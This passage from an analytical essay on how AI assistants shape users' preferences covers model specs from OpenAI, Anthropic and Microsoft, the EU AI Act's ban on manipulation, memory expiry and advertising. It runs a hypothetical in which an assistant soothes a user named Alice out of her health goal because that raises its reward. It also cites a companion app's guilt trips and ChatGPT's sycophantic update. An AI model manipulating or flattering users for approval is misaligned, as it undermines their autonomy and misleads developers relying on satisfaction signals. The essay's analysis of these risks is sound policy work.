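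These values can conflict when someone asks for something that seems to go against what matters to her. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want a model to aim for immediate approval. It also doesn't want the model to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which it says risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it and help her think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

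Of the criteria for legitimate influence, this criterion comes closest to letting people direct how they change. The model has a reason to speak up about what a user might approve of on reflection, but no authority to act on it for her. It still has to judge when a second thought is worth raising. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

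KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes the Spec's new rules about memory. A model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A model that followed these rules would not have stored "User likes Nirvana" after a single request for similar bands. Newsroom America adds that users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

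Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on what people would approve of. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. The constitution also forbids Claude to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. It suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

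This combines reflective approval with a ban on manipulation and leaves Claude to judge what a person would endorse. The ban is important because approval alone would be a weak safeguard. Tom, who came to prefer his companion app to his friends, might sincerely endorse his reliance on it, but the app's guilt trips would still be unacceptable. When someone asks for help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

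Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This also resembles the criterion of steering, but here people steer the machine. An assistant could obey every instruction and accept every shutdown while soothing Alice out of her wish to be healthy. A ranking of this kind leaves the model to judge how it should influence someone who is content to leave it running.

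These documents describe intended behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Training that rewards approval can also undermine a written rule against seeking it, as ChatGPT's sycophantic update showed.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

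The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to establish every element of Article 5(1)(a). The table's last column applies these elements to the assistant that soothed Alice.

| Element | What it involves | Alice's assistant |
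|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | This covers both developers and businesses that use their systems | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | One of the three is enough | Disputable, because nobody planned the soothing |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | A harmful effect counts even if nobody aimed at it | Probably met if she eats much worse |
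| It appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Pressure or false information might do this | Depends on whether it misled her about her health |
| The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | This requires a baseline | Met if she would have kept to her diet |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Minor harm is not enough | Depends on her health problems |

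The word "purposefully" may not exclude Alice's case. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it to. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggest judging a system's purpose from its behaviour. They cite an account in which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and gains from it. This test would exclude accidents but cover a systematic pattern of soothing that raised the assistant's reward.

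Franklin and her co-authors mainly object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. They were writing about a 2023 draft, but the final text also refers only to behaviour. Suppose an assistant gradually makes someone fond of risky investments, and she buys some months later. While her preferences are changing, there is no distorted behaviour to identify, and by the time she invests, she is buying what she wants. They would therefore also prohibit systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

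The gap is real but narrower than it first looks. The final text does not require the decision to follow immediately, so the autumn purchase could still count as an effect of what happened in the spring. Impaired decision-making is harder to establish, because an investor who has acquired a taste for risk may fully understand what she is buying. Adding preferences to the Act would cover her case, but a regulator would then have to show what she would otherwise have wanted. The Act would also have to keep requiring manipulation or deception, because otherwise it would prohibit teaching that changes people's preferences.

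The 2023 draft also protected people from systems that exploited their "known or predicted personality traits". Franklin and colleagues recommended extending this to a person's whole psychological profile, including how suggestible she is. The final Article 5(1)(b) instead covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. An assistant that learned from its memory that a user gives in easily to flattery could exploit that without breaching this provision.

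### Other European rules

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require significant harm. It bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the law defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition well. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers.

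The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 on subjects including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text before it can become law.

Even a clear rule may be hard to enforce against an assistant built from several companies' products. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that EU law assigns duties by role, such as provider or deployer, while one agent may combine a model, a memory and tools from different suppliers. If Alice's assistant used one firm's model and another's record of her moods, a regulator would have to work out whether the model or the record caused the soothing. The revised Product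 Liability Directive helps people claim compensation for defective software without proving fault, but a change in someone's tastes is not in itself an injury.

### Letting users see memory, and letting it expire

If users can read and edit an assistant's memory, they can correct a wrong guess before it affects many later answers. But checking takes time, and few people will do it often. A list of entries also doesn't show how each one changes the assistant's answers. OpenAI tries to address this in its rules. According to KIberblick, the rules state that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, and that the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context.

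A model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong, however. A "show me this without my profile" button would be more reliable, because the user could compare the two answers herself. It would roughly double the computation needed for any answer she checked. Neither feature would reveal how the assistant had already shaped her preferences. If the assistant has made Alice content with fast food and a profile entry records this, she will leave the entry unchanged because it is accurate.

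Expiry is meant to prevent lock-in. A simple version gives each piece of evidence a weight of

$$2^{-t/h}$$

where $t$ is its age and $h$ is its half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, a burger order counts for an eighth of its original weight after 90 days. That seems reasonable for a passing want, but it would be dangerous for a nut allergy. Goals and commitments need a review date instead, when the assistant asks whether they still hold. The software therefore has to tell these kinds of preference apart, which it often can't do from a sentence such as "I'm vegetarian".

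Expiry can also make shaping worse. After six months, Alice's instruction to help her be healthier would have a weight of 1/64, while her recent contentment would count almost in full. The system would then give little weight to its best evidence of what she wanted before the assistant influenced her. A better design would stop acting automatically on old preferences but keep a dated record that the user can consult or delete.

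### Asking, and offering something unexpected

Asking before acting on an inference is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the inference is wrong, $L$ is the loss from acting on it, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting the user. OpenAI's Spec gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. If there were a 2% chance of fraud on a $3,000 bill, the expected loss would be $60, which is well worth a few seconds of the user's attention. For a dinner suggestion, the loss may be only a moment's irritation, so a guess is fine.

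This calculation can mislead an assistant that considers each answer separately. A wrong guess about someone's politics might do little harm in one answer but affect hundreds of answers. An assistant should therefore ask the user about the inferences it uses most, even if no single use seems important. The question should leave room for an answer the assistant hasn't thought of, since asking can itself create a preference.

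Developers could also offer options from outside the user's profile. Wang and colleagues found that once models had a user's profile, they left out many suggestions that would have suited her. A developer could have the model draw up its list without the profile, remove anything that breaks a firm constraint such as an allergy, and use the profile only to rank the rest. The list would be longer and fit the user less well on average. Someone would also have to choose the unfamiliar options, and companies would be willing to pay to be among them. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act offers a legal precedent. It requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling.

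Users may not mind much if an assistant personalizes less. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, with and without their own memories. When the model was told to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the version with memory 43.3% of the time and the version without it 40.6%. Aggressive personalization made memory clearly less popular. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (59.5% to 30.7%). The researchers selected questions for which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

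### Rewarding later approval

Developers could give more weight to what users think weeks after a conversation, so that models would not be rewarded for flattery users come to regret. Even a short delay can change people's judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They had learned nothing in between about which answer was better, so immediate ratings are partly noise.

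Waiting makes training slower, and a developer can't easily tell which of a hundred conversations produced a user's satisfaction a month later. Using another model to judge answers in place of users is quicker, but the study found that automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than users did, so an assistant trained on their verdicts could learn to personalize more than people like. A reward model trained on users' own judgements predicted 72.8% of their clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a model judging without that training.

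Judging an assistant by users' later approval still rewards influence that people come to like. A developer could partly correct for this by asking users whether the assistant helped with the goal they set at the start. Alice might be satisfied with her assistant but admit that it hasn't helped her eat better.

### Keeping advertising out of advice

In January 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would show clearly labeled ads below its answers and that the ads would not influence the answers. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in many countries to choose which ads and posts they see on its other services.

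Placing an ad in a separate box helps users avoid mistaking it for advice. But the advertising system can still use what the assistant remembers about them, which ChatGPT allows for users who have enabled personalized ads, and a developer can still reward the assistant for keeping people talking about things they might buy. A stricter separation would keep memories away from the advertising system and exclude advertising revenue from every measure used to train or select models. An auditor could test the result by asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads.

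This separation costs money, and ads help pay for a service that many people use for free. A company that relies on subscriptions still has a conflict of interest, because it gains when users feel they can't do without the product.

### Is it paternalistic to guard people against themselves?

Under some of these safeguards, an assistant could make it harder for an adult to get what she wants now. The assistant sees only part of her life and may be wrong about what is good for her. It is also a company's product, so one company's view of a good life could affect hundreds of millions of people. In a related argument, OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. The concern is just as serious when a company decides what is good for an individual,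 such as Alice.

One reply is that most of the measures leave the user in charge. An assistant that mentions a forgotten goal or adds an unfamiliar option doesn't prevent her from doing anything. Mowshowitz similarly summarizes OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad idea but letting them go ahead. But repeated warnings can wear someone down. An assistant that questions every burger but never a salad makes one choice harder than the other, like a website that makes refusing harder than accepting. The user should be able to turn such warnings off, and the assistant shouldn't start them without a good reason to think she wants them.

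Defenders of safeguards can also point out that people sometimes ask for restraint. A company that enforces Alice's own rule isn't imposing its idea of health on her. She has since withdrawn the rule, but the assistant's refusal doesn't stop her from telephoning the restaurant. The assistant has only declined to help her break a rule she made. This argument will weaken if people come to depend on assistants for nearly everything they buy.

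The most convincing reply to the objection is that restricting developers is different from restricting users. A company that stops rewarding its assistant for soothing people, or stops using stored memories about them to sell them things, doesn't overrule anyone's wishes, so the objection has little force against such measures. It is strongest against refusals and delays that the user never chose.

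### What the measures would do for Alice

In the first version of Alice's story, she asks her assistant to refuse unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. OpenAI warns against treating a predicted decision as a real one, but that doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because Alice really did make the earlier decision. The rule that explicit instructions outrank inferred preferences doesn't settle it either, because both of her instructions are explicit.

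The assistant could have avoided much of this difficulty by asking, when she first gave the instruction, how firmly to hold her to it and when they should review it. It could then have stored the rule in her own words, with the date and her reason. OpenAI already offers something similar for its always-on agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" that users set and a separate check before the agents act.

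If Alice had chosen to have changes to her rule take effect the next morning, the assistant would decline to order fast food tonight, but she could cancel the rule for tomorrow. The delay keeps one evening's hunger from overriding her commitment without binding her to it for years. If she had chosen only a reminder, the assistant would mention the rule once and then place the order. A reminder is also the better default if nobody asked her which she wanted, unless the meal would be medically dangerous, because one bad dinner usually matters less than overruling an adult about her own food.

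The second version, in which the assistant soothes Alice until she no longer wants to be healthier, is harder to fix. She would find nothing wrong in its memory, letting old memories expire would delete her original goal, and she would still be satisfied a month later. The developer can help most at an earlier stage, by not rewarding the assistant for her satisfaction alone. The assistant could also keep her goal on record and tell her every few months whether its help has matched that goal. For example, it could tell her that she asked in January for help eating better and that it has since ordered fast food on 40 evenings.

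She might reply that she no longer cares. The assistant should accept that answer when helping her with dinner, since it has no right to force her old goal on her. But the developer shouldn't count her reply as evidence that the assistant has served her well.
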